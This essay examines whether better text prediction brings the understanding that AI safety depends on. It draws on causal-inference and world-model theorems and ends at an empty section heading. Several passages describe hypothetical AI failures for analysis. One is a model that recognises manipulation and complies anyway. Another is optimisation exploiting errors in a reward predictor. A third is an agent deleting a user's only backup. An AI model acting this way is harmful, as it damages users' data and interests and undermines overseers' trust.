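# Whether accurate prediction is enough to make AI systems safe, or understanding is also needed

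## Prediction, understanding and the abilities that safety depends on

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train them mainly to predict text, and the models have become more capable as their predictions have improved. Safe behaviour depends on abilities such as recognising attempts at manipulation and working out what someone wants from an ambiguous instruction. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities develop on their own as prediction improves, or require an understanding of how things work that a model can lack even when it predicts accurately.

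The answer affects where safety work should go. If better prediction brings the abilities that safety depends on, much of the remaining work is getting models to use them. If it does not, a model could predict text extremely well and still fail in the unusual situation where its judgement mattered most, and a better average score would be weak evidence that it was safe.

### How language models learn

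Training begins with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the network receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position gives a probability for every token that might come next. The training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. This is called next-token prediction, and it makes up the long first stage of training, called pretraining.

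Surprisal measures the model's error on a single token. If the model gave probability p to the token that appeared, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives three. The loss is the average surprisal over all the tokens. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of two bits is a perplexity of four, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Predictive accuracy means low average loss on unseen data that resembles the training data. Because it is an average, a model can improve it a good deal without improving on some rare kind of text.

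Surprisal also gives the number of bits needed to store the text using the model, so people in the field speak of prediction and compression almost interchangeably. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats progress on compression as the key to the whole course of AI. The paper includes a record of OpenAI's own models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that these models have been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

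Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it behaves in a particular way, for instance as an assistant. Much of this work uses human feedback. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that people's judgements train a reward function, which scores outputs, and that the reward function then produces the data that trains the model.

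The conditions a model is used in differ from those it was trained in, which is called distribution shift. Good behaviour before the shift may not reveal what that behaviour depended on, so researchers also look inside the network. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a fact from the network's internal activity, such as whether a statement in the input is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change the internal activity and see what happens to the output.

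### What it is to understand something

People who argue about whether machines understand don't always mean the same thing by the word. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) start from what people use the concept for. People have to decide whom to rely on and whom to learn from, so they want to know who has robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably across varied situations. Robust competence is hard to observe, because a track record covers only a small share of cases, mostly routine ones. Two students with the same exam marks may do very differently when the questions change. So people use quicker checks, such as asking for the principle behind an answer, posing a what-if question or trying a hard case. Queloz and Beckmann's Proxy Hypothesis is that the concept of understanding developed as an efficient stand-in for robust competence.

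On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of its relational structure, which is an internal representation of how its parts connect and depend on one another. In their example of a car engine, a novice driver may know the rule "if the temperature gauge is in the red, pull over". A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid has to circulate, and that a faulty thermostat can block it, and can therefore predict which repair will work when an engine malfunctions in a new way. The novice's rule is a heuristic, which gives right answers in familiar cases without representing the domain. This definition does not restrict understanding to humans, and it makes understanding a matter of degree.

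Astronomy illustrates degrees of understanding well. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with great precision over two decades but could not predict where they would go. Johannes Kepler compressed the records into three laws: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, they sweep out equal areas in equal times, and the more distant ones take longer to go round. With these laws he could predict positions to a small fraction of a degree, but he could not say why the planets moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained why, and they also applied to moons, comets and falling objects. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, tell the same history and emphasize causes. Newton had a causal model, one that can be used to work out what would happen if something were different. Kepler's and Newton's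 laws are about equally good for predicting where Venus will be on an ordinary night. But Kepler's laws don't include the Sun's mass, so only Newton's can be used to calculate what would happen to the orbits if the Sun lost half of it.

Much of the difficulty with AI arises because equal scores on familiar data don't show which of two models will cope with a change. How well a model compresses its data doesn't show this either. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The book gets shorter because the stenographer has found patterns in the notation, but this doesn't help anyone predict the position of Venus. They argue that all compression exploits some structure, so one needs to find out which structure. For a language model, the candidates are relations among words and relations among the things the words are about, though the structure of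 language can itself be deep, as grammar is.

Their account also leads to an expectation about what sort of understanding prediction will produce. Write L(M) for the number of bits it takes to describe a model M, and L(D | M) for the bits needed to describe the data D once you have the model, which is the total surprisal from before. Human mental models, they propose, keep down the sum

L(D | M) + λ L(M)

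where λ is the weight on simplicity. Human memory is small, so simple models have an advantage. Social life adds to the pressure, since an expert has to show competence in a short conversation and a teacher has to get it across in a lesson. The result tends to be explicit understanding, the kind that people can state, check and pass on. A network in pretraining has billions of weights available and no need to teach anyone. Where accuracy is the only pressure, Queloz and Beckmann expect opaque understanding: "high predictive power coupled with illegible complexity". They place many current deep-learning systems there, along with large climate models.

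This argument is about pressures, and how illegible a given network is has to be determined empirically. Opacity does not imply fragility either, but the two are connected. A learner has only past data to learn from, and superficial correlations can help it predict that data without helping it predict future data. A preference for simple models is one protection against this, so a system under less pressure to be simple has less of this protection.

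### Whether predicting text requires understanding it

Sutskever gave the best-known argument that accurate prediction requires understanding. He made it in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day after GPT-4 was released. Thompson transcribed the conversation in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever's example was a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that predicting that word well requires having understood the book. As Queloz and Beckmann put it, guessing "the butler" will not do; an accurate prediction needs some grasp of the facts, the lies and the motives.

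The story rests on the general claim that text is a "projection of the world", so a network that gets better at predicting text learns more about whatever produced it. As evidence, Sutskever noted that networks trained only on text can report that red is more like orange than like blue, and that an early OpenAI network, trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, contained a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. He extended the claim to minds, telling Patel that people's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that "all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction". If that is right, a good enough predictor will have what it needs to recognise a manipulator.

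The argument is weaker for an actual predictor than for a perfect one. If a network has narrowed the culprit down to eight equally likely suspects, its remaining uncertainty adds three bits to its loss once, when the culprit is named. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.00003 bits per token, a very faint signal compared with everything else the network could still improve. The argument therefore has most force late in training, after the easy gains in grammar and style have been made. Even then, a network could get some of the names right with a heuristic, such as picking whoever the author has made least suspicious. These points don't refute Sutskever's claim, which was one of degree, that better prediction brings more understanding, but the claim doesn't specify how much understanding a given loss implies. By November 2025 Sutskever was discussing with Patel why humans generalise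 better than models do, which is hard to square with the most ambitious reading of the 2023 argument.

Mitchell and Krakauer reason in the other direction, from failures. They treat the brittleness of AI systems, meaning unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, as a key sign that the systems do not understand. Their clearest case is an older language model, BERT, on a test of reasoning that required it to pick which of two statements was consistent with an argument. BERT came close to human performance. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they removed this cue from the test, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Relying on such cues is called shortcut learning, and Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that many subtler shortcuts remained undetected.

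Mitchell and Krakauer were writing about the models of 2022, and most of the weaknesses they listed are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Their inference from brittleness to a lack of understanding holds up better, but anyone who uses it must also count a decline in brittleness as evidence for understanding. A single mistake should not count for much either way, since Newton's physics also gives wrong answers in places. Queloz and Beckmann suggest looking at the pattern of errors, because someone who understands a domain makes errors that reflect the limits of their model, while someone who does not understand it fails erratically. Mitchell and Krakauer left open the possibility that correlations on an enormous scale might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. In a 2022 survey they cite, 480 language researchers split 51 to 49 per cent on whether a model trained only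 on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the problem with language models is what they predict. He left Meta to found AMI, a company that is building an alternative. AMI has about a billion dollars of initial funding, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In Seoul in October, LeCun argued that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He noted that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun wants systems that learn physical laws and causal relations and predict the results of possible actions. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) quotes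 him as saying that he cannot imagine a true agent that can't foresee the consequences of its actions.

LeCun does want AI systems to predict, but he is betting that they must be trained directly to forecast what will happen if they take an action, which differs from a record of what people wrote. He calls what they must learn a world model, an internal representation of the states of a domain and how they change. Sutskever used the same term for what language models already acquire. Mitchell, whom 蒋 also quotes, complains that the term has become a label for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody has settled what such a model must contain. In narrow domains, researchers can at least check whether a network has learned one, and they have done so with networks that learned from planetary orbits, Kepler's subject. Although LeCun is sceptical about language models, he has "zero concerns"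 about human extinction from AI, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Having a competence, using it, and being able to check

Much of this argument concerns whether the system has the abilities that safety requires. Safety also depends on whether the system uses them, and on whether the people responsible for it understand it well enough to know whether it does. People debating prediction and understanding often conflate these three questions.

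Sutskever distinguished between a model having an ability and using it as developers want. In his conversation with Huang, he said that pretraining does not specify the desired behaviour. A pretrained model predicts how a random text from the internet would continue, given its beginning. If the text starts like a fraudster's letter to a pensioner, the accurate continuation is more fraud, and a model that better understands the pensioner's fears will write a more effective letter. Developers have to get the behaviour they want through fine-tuning and human feedback. Sutskever described this stage as communicating to the model what they want it to be, not teaching it new knowledge.

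A model's behaviour may not show whether it lacks a competence or has it and fails to use it. For example, a model that complies with a manipulative request may have missed the manipulation, in which case better prediction might help. Or it may represent the manipulation accurately and comply anyway, in which case better prediction would either change nothing or make things worse. The right remedy depends on which explanation is true, which is a large part of why researchers use probes and interventions in addition to behavioural tests.

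Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that "our understanding of our models is still quite rudimentary", and expected assurance to come from a combination of behavioural tests, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and examination of the network's insides. Opaque understanding is hard to verify, because a system could have the competence and use it reliably while people could confirm this only from its track record. Track records are weak evidence, which is why people found the concept of understanding useful in the first place.

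The usual quick checks for understanding also work less well on machines. Asking a person for an explanation is a good check because people find it hard to explain a subject consistently without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann make this claim only about humans. A language model has been trained on a vast number of explanations, and Mitchell and Krakauer warn that tests that are reliable for people may give misleading results when the test-taker can draw on correlations no person could hold in mind.

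### Why manipulation and intent are the test cases

Recognising manipulation and intent tests the link between prediction and understanding more severely than most abilities do, because the decisive facts are usually not in the words. "Everyone else on your team has already signed" may be useful information or pressure, depending on whether it is true, what the speaker knows and what the speaker wants. People also disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A heuristic about suspicious phrases will catch the clumsy cases, but to do better, a system needs some model of what people believe and want. Sutskever holds that prediction supplies such a model.

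Manipulators also adapt. A language model that relied on surface cues, as BERT relied on "not", might do well on every example collected so far and then fail against someone who had learned to avoid those cues. Most distribution shifts are accidental, but this opponent would create one deliberately to exploit the system's weakness. Average loss would barely reflect this weakness, because the words whose prediction depends on detecting a subtle manipulation make up a tiny share of any large body of text, like the culprit's name in the novel.

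An AI system can misread what a user intends even when no opponent is involved. Suppose someone tells a software agent to free up space on a disk. Deleting the only backup would satisfy the literal request, but hardly anyone who made it would want that. To see the problem, the agent needs a model of why people keep backups and what would follow from losing one, so LeCun's demand for foresight about consequences applies even to an ordinary office task.

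Both abilities are as useful for doing harm as for preventing it. A system that knows a person's hopes and weak points well enough to spot an attempt to exploit them could also make such an attempt itself. A high score on a test of recognition is therefore evidence that the system has the ability, but not of how the system will use it.

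## Proofs about what an accurate predictor must have learned

Sutskever's argument about the detective novel is informal, but mathematics can settle parts of it. Theorems about loss guarantee rather little about understanding. Theorems about agents that succeed across many goals or conditions guarantee a good deal more, but they assume that the agents succeed.

### Prediction and compression

The link between prediction and compression is exact. Suppose a model M gives a whole text x the probability D_M(x), which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each token in turn. A method called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a code. It lays out all possible texts in dictionary order along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each text a stretch as long as its probability. To store a text, the encoder writes down a binary number that picks out its stretch. Long stretches need few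 digits, so likely texts get short codes. If Enc(x) is the code for x, then

len(Enc(x)) ≤ −log₂ D_M(x) + 2

A text with probability 1/8 therefore takes at most five bits. The first term on the right is the total surprisal, so the code is never more than two bits longer than the model's loss added up over the whole text. For a novel, two bits are nothing. Averaging over texts from the true distribution D gives

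expected length ≤ H(D) + KL(D ‖ D_M) + 2

Here H(D) is the entropy of the texts, the randomness that no predictor can remove. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is zero only when the two agree, and it is the only part of the loss that training can reduce.

Any statistical regularity that the model misses therefore makes the code longer, however deep the regularity is. Sutskever's argument is right that a predictor with no excess loss would name the culprit with as much confidence as the clues allow. But the formula uses only the model's probabilities, so two networks with the same probabilities produce the same codes, even if one derives them from a few laws and the other from billions of special cases. The code length also leaves out the bits needed to describe the model itself, the L(M) in Queloz and Beckmann's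 sum, so a model that nobody can interpret can still produce a short code.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. Predictors built from compression programs have performed poorly compared with language models. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain why in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They proved that an efficient compressor yields an equally good predictor if it is monotone, meaning that the codes keep the dictionary order of the texts. Their construction feeds random bits to the decoder. Each k-bit code comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so texts with short codes are likely outputs. Because the codes keep the order, texts with the same beginning have adjacent codes. A binary search can then measure what share of the random bit strings decode to those texts, which gives the next-token probabilities.

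Without monotonicity, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. Mazor and colleagues showed that, if they do, there are data that an efficient program can compress perfectly but on which every efficient next-token predictor does badly, with an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the text. As an illustration, suppose each line of a file gives a very large number and then its two prime factors. A compressor with access to the whole line can store only the factors, since multiplying them restores the number. A predictor reading from left to right gets the number first and would have to factor it to predict the rest of the line. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, the predictor will do badly on the factors even if it has learned the file's rule exactly.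 So a high loss on some data does not prove a lack of understanding either.

### What observations leave open

A predictor with no excess loss has the right probabilities for data like its training data, but safety often depends on what would happen if somebody acted. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns what one observation reveals about another, doing concerns what would happen if someone changed something, and imagining concerns what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently.

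The proofs use a structural causal model to describe a piece of the world. The model consists of hidden background factors, their probabilities, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its causes. Intervening on a variable X means replacing its function with a fixed value. Setting X to 1 is written do(X=1).

Suppose a company has logs of conversations with an AI assistant. X is 1 if the assistant agreed with the user, and Y is 1 if the user was satisfied. The assistant agreed half the time, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Users were satisfied in 80 per cent of the conversations in which it agreed and in 20 per cent of the others, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. The company wants to know how often users would be satisfied if the assistant always agreed, which is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)).

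If agreement causes satisfaction, the answer is 0.8. But perhaps the cause is the user's mood, which the logs do not record. Half the users arrive in a good mood, say things the assistant agrees with, and end up satisfied with probability 0.8. The rest arrive in a bad mood, say things it disagrees with, and end up satisfied with probability 0.2. The agreement itself does nothing. Making the assistant agree leaves the moods as they were, so

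P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

| | Agreement causes satisfaction | Hidden mood causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satisfied, where the assistant agreed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Satisfied, where it did not agree | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Satisfied, if the company makes it always agree | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Each possible log entry has the same probability under both accounts. A predictor based on either would therefore have the same loss, about 1.72 bits per conversation, and no number of further logs would show which account is correct. But training the assistant to agree would raise satisfaction from 50 to 80 per cent under one account and would not raise it under the other. An experiment in which a coin toss decides whether the assistant agrees, regardless of the user's mood, would show which account is correct.

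The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this example. For every structural causal model, there is another that matches it on all observations but differs on the effect of some intervention. When the observed variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues construct this second model much as in the mood story, with a single hidden factor that drives all the variables. They also proved that knowing the effects of every intervention almost never determines what would have happened in a particular case, in the sense that a causal model drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception.

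An observed correlation can even have the opposite sign from the effect of an intervention. In an example from the same work, 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. But only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if no one did. The drug helps people who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and physicians prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. A perfect predictor of the hospital's records would correctly associate the drug with survival in those records.

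*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) extends the theorem to neural networks of any size. Because the limit lies in the data, even a very large network trained only on observations is not guaranteed to predict the effects of interventions correctly. It might still do so, for instance because it favours simple explanations and the truth is simple. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading their theorem as a ban on causal inference. Someone who already knows part of the causal structure, or makes fairly mild assumptions about it, can often work out more from observations.

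A flawless record in use also doesn't show that a model is right about actions the agent never took. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent's world model predicts that every available action leads to a bad state. The agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it always takes the same one, which does lead to the bad state. Every prediction that gets tested is correct, however long the agent runs, but the record doesn't show whether another action would have led to a better state.

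### Agents that cope with changed conditions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that handles interventions well must have causal knowledge, which observations alone may not provide. The agent makes one decision based on some observations and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Interventions then change the environment by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or reversing it, either with certainty or with some probability. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the agent has no regret under any such intervention, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables it never observes.

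The theorem has three further conditions. The decision must not alter the parts of the environment that determine its utility, as in image classification. The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore it. Finally, the result covers "almost all" environments, excluding those in which the numbers happen to cancel exactly. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows what has changed. This strengthens the theorem, because an agent that had to find out for itself would need at least as much knowledge. The demanding requirement is robustness to every mixture of changes to every variable.

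The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision switches. In the chat log example, suppose an agent bets on whether the user will be satisfied and wins one point if it is right. Let p be P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the unknown probability that the user is satisfied when the assistant is made to agree. Now suppose a lottery decides what happens. With probability q the assistant is made to agree, and with probability 1 − q it agrees but something else happens that makes the user certain to be dissatisfied. The chance of satisfaction is qp, so the agent should bet on satisfaction only if q is greater than 1/(2p). If agreement causes satisfaction, p is 0.8 and the agent switches at q = 0.625. If mood is responsible, p is 0.5 and betting on satisfaction never has the advantage. We can therefore calculate p from the point where the agent switches, which we could not do from the logs. Richens and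 Everitt repeat the procedure for one variable after another until they have the whole causal model.

Real agents make mistakes. When the regret is at most some small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, an agent that plans with a slightly wrong causal model has regret that grows in proportion to the model's error, as long as its utility function is correct (separate theorems cover errors in the reward). For this class of tasks, then, being robust is roughly equivalent to having an accurate causal model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

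These results don't make causal knowledge easy to acquire. Richens and Everitt point out that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the training data don't determine which model is correct. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this limits how robust an agent can be guaranteed to be. Without further assumptions, no method of training on the chat logs alone can ensure that an agent will be right about the effects of making the assistant agree.

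### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the state in full and does not choose at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

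|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This proof also relies on a switch. Suppose the agent has to take action a in state s 100 times. With its first move, it must commit to one of two outcomes, that the action leads to s′ at most r times or that it leads there more than r times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. A good agent commits to the more likely outcome, so as r rises from zero, its choice changes when r passes the typical number of arrivals. If it switches when r is about 30, the probability that the action leads to s′ is about 0.3.

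For example, if P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the estimate can be off by at most 0.075 when n is 101, and by at most 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.022 when n is 10,001. Competence over long sequences therefore requires an accurate model, even if the agent is quite unreliable.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that a competent agent with a limited horizon need not have learned some rare transitions at all. Those transitions may be the ones that matter for safety. Average loss has the same limitation, because it can be low even when a model predicts rare events badly.

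But the assumptions may be stricter than necessary. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The researchers still recovered a good model from the agents' choices, with an average error that shrank roughly as 1/√n.

Short-sighted agents, which only have to reach their goals with their next action, are an exception. They need to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance at such goals reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that only had to pick the next reply most likely to please could do without a model of where the conversation was going. A next-token predictor also works one step at a time, but it has to output probabilities,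 and multiplying them gives a probability for every longer text. It therefore contains a model of how text unfolds. The theorem does not establish whether it also contains a model of the world that the text describes.

Work in 2026 relaxed several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random and do not see the whole state. For the result to hold, a randomising agent's failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin on every either-or goal gets at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that can carry out language instructions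 must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to what users want.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves "selection theorems", which derive an agent's internal structure from the tasks it does well. The theorems require low regret only on average over a family of tests. The basic step is a bet between two options. If one succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w gives up 0.75w of the best possible success rate, so a regret of 3 per cent means that it picks the worse option 4 per cent of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore tell clearly different options apart, but it can often pick the worse of two nearly equal ones. Adding up such bets gives a bound on the average error in the recovered transition probabilities. For example, the bound is about 0.05 when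 n = 10,000 and the average regret is 2 per cent.

Nayebi shows that when an agent sees only part of the state, low regret forces its memory to separate histories that lead to different results on the tests. The memory need not keep distinctions that no test depends on. An assistant could therefore do well on a large set of conversations without distinguishing sincere from manipulative flattery, if its results never depended on the difference. The recovered model covers the effects of actions but not, in general, what would have happened in a particular case. Judgements about manipulation often require knowing this, since they may depend on whether a particular person would have agreed without the pressure.

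### From low loss to robust competence

All these theorems about agents show that a competent agent must have certain knowledge. Inferring safety from better prediction would instead require a theorem showing that low loss implies competence under changed conditions. The causal hierarchy theorem rules out any general result of that kind for purely observational data, because two worlds can produce the same data even when different decisions are best in each.

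Lower loss can even accompany worse performance on the causal question. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on an artificial world in which some variables cause others. Random noise occasionally flipped a variable's sign after its causes had set its value. Each training example listed some variables with their values, and the network predicted each value from those before it. Sometimes a variable's effects came before it in the list. Effects carry information about whether the sign flipped, so a network that used them predicted the recorded values better than one that had no access to them, but was worse at predicting the value that the causes alone would have produced. Arpit proved that the best possible predictor has the same weakness, so a larger network or more data would not remove it.

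The network in this experiment gave the best answer to the question it was trained on, but problems arise when someone relies on it for a different question. Something similar may happen when a language model reads "the answer is 42" in a maths problem and gives 42 as its answer, since people who state an answer are usually right. Arpit inserted false hints and irrelevant facts into the training data while keeping the correct answers. On school maths problems with such distractions, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 70.6 per cent.

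*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) makes a broader claim, that predictive training favours whatever is easiest to predict over whatever matters. Its theorem covers only a learner that reduces a system and its surroundings to a single number and then predicts that number's next value. Such a learner can lower its error by choosing a number that hardly varies, which is roughly what happens in the paper's worked case. A language model cannot do this, because the text determines what it must predict. Liu's experiment with a simulated oscillator is more informative. When the oscillator's surroundings changed, median error rose by 82 per cent for networks trained to predict both the oscillator and its surroundings, but did not rise for networks trained to predict only the oscillator. This supports LeCun's view that it matters what a system learns to predict, though a toy oscillator is very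 different from language.

The theorems also do not show that a competent agent's model is explicit. In these proofs, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could calculate one from the choices the agent makes when given enough goals or changed conditions. Richens and colleagues say that this does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as implicitly containing a world model.

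Richens and Everitt argue from their theorem that if a controller is robust enough, it must be possible to extract an interpretable causal model from it. They see this as hopeful because people increasingly rely on systems that predict things no one understands, such as how proteins fold. But extraction is hard at scale. By Nayebi's count, the 2025 proof needs on the order of n goals for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, that is already about 100,000 goals, and nobody could list the states of an ordinary office. Even a complete extraction might produce billions of correct probabilities that no one could take in, which would still be opaque understanding in Queloz and Beckmann's sense.

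### Text as a record of interventions

The causal hierarchy theorem does not stop a language model from learning about the effects of interventions from text, because text, unlike the chat logs, includes reports of what happened when people changed things. Medical journals report randomised trials, repair manuals describe which fix cures which fault, and programmers post the code they altered along with the result. Bareinboim and colleagues draw the corollary that answering a question about doing takes knowledge of doing or of something higher in the hierarchy, and the report of an experiment is knowledge of doing. If the training text included the result of the coin-toss experiment with the assistant, a model could learn the answer from that. It could also combine the logs with general knowledge of why people like agreement, which is the sort of inference from partial causal knowledge that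 the theorem permits.

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the rewards. Bareinboim and colleagues classify this as doing. A coding agent that edits a program and runs the tests, for example, is carrying out small experiments. So the theorem applies to particular questions that the varied training data leave open, and it gives no reason to think that language models lack causal knowledge in general.

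Some of those questions matter a great deal for safety. Most actions people write about were not randomised. People agree, apologise and threaten for reasons that also affect what happens next, as the physicians' reasons did in the drug example. A predictor that learns from their accounts also learns this confusion of causes. The record is also thinnest for new situations. There are no reports yet of how a new model will affect the people who use it, or of a form of manipulation that someone will invent next year. A sufficiently good model may well handle such cases by applying what it has learned about people and causes. But continuing a written account of an experiment is a different task from using its result in a decision. These proofs cannot show whether training on the first task produces the ability to do the second. Experiments can test this, starting with small networks in worlds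 with known rules.

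## Proofs about whether it is safe to act on an accurate predictor

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a predictor can learn from observations. Even when a predictor has learned the right probabilities, acting on them creates problems that a low average loss does not reveal.

### Rare dangers in an average

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is manipulative, and a predictor has to give each conversation a probability of being so. A perfect detector gives 1 to the manipulative ones and 0 to the rest, so its loss is zero. A predictor that can't tell them apart does best by giving every conversation the same probability, 0.00001. Its average loss is

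−0.00001 × log₂ 0.00001 − 0.99999 × log₂ 0.99999 ≈ 0.00018 bits

or about 0.000125 nats, the equivalent unit for natural logarithms. This predictor detects nothing. Yet it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives probability p happen a share p of the time. Overconfidence costs little more. A predictor that put the chance at one in a billion every time would lose about 0.0003 bits per conversation. For comparison, a language model with a loss of two bits per token loses 2,000 bits on a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Even if recognising manipulation saved it 50 bits in each manipulative conversation, its average loss would fall by only 0.0005 bits per conversation.

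Developers can strengthen the signal by changing the mix of examples. If half the training conversations were manipulative, a predictor that couldn't distinguish them from the rest would incur a full bit of extra loss on each conversation. Someone has to find and label the manipulative examples first, so this works best for dangers people already recognise.

### Choosing whatever the predictor rates best

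An error on one case in 100,000 does little damage if the system meets such cases only by chance. It can do much more if the system searches for the option with the best predicted result, because the search tends to pick options that the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the predictor's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest rating will be about 3.2 points too high on average. With a million plans, it will be about 4.9 points too high, even though the ratings are unbiased overall.

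Nothing goes wrong in that example, since all the plans are equally good. To see when a low average error guarantees a good decision, let each action have a true value between 0 and 1, and let ε be the predictor's average error over the actions in its data. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted value. If every available action makes up at least a share d of the data, then

regret ≤ ε / d

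The agent picks a worse action only if the predictor overrates that action, underrates the best one, or both, and these two errors must add up to at least the regret. If an action makes up at least a share d of the data, an error on it adds at least d times its size to the average error. With ε = 0.0001 and d = 0.01, regret is therefore at most 0.01. But if the rarest action makes up only one in 100,000 of the data, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1.

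The software agent that has to free up disk space shows how bad the result can be. Suppose one in 100,000 of the recorded plans deletes the only backup. The predictor rates those plans 1, although their true value is 0, and rates every other plan correctly. The best of the other plans is worth 0.9. The predictor's average error is only 0.00001, but an agent that always picks the highest-rated plan will delete the backup every time.

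The reward functions used in fine-tuning are predictors of this kind, and reinforcement learning searches for outputs that they rate highly. One protection is to keep the agent close to the data. If it takes no action more than ten times as often as that action occurs in the data, it will delete the backup at most once in 10,000 tasks, which still allows up to 100 deletions in a million tasks. Developers often use a softer version of this limit, penalising a model for drifting from its pretrained behaviour. But the limit also stops the agent from regularly taking an excellent action that is rare in the data.

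### Forecasts that stay accurate after causing harm

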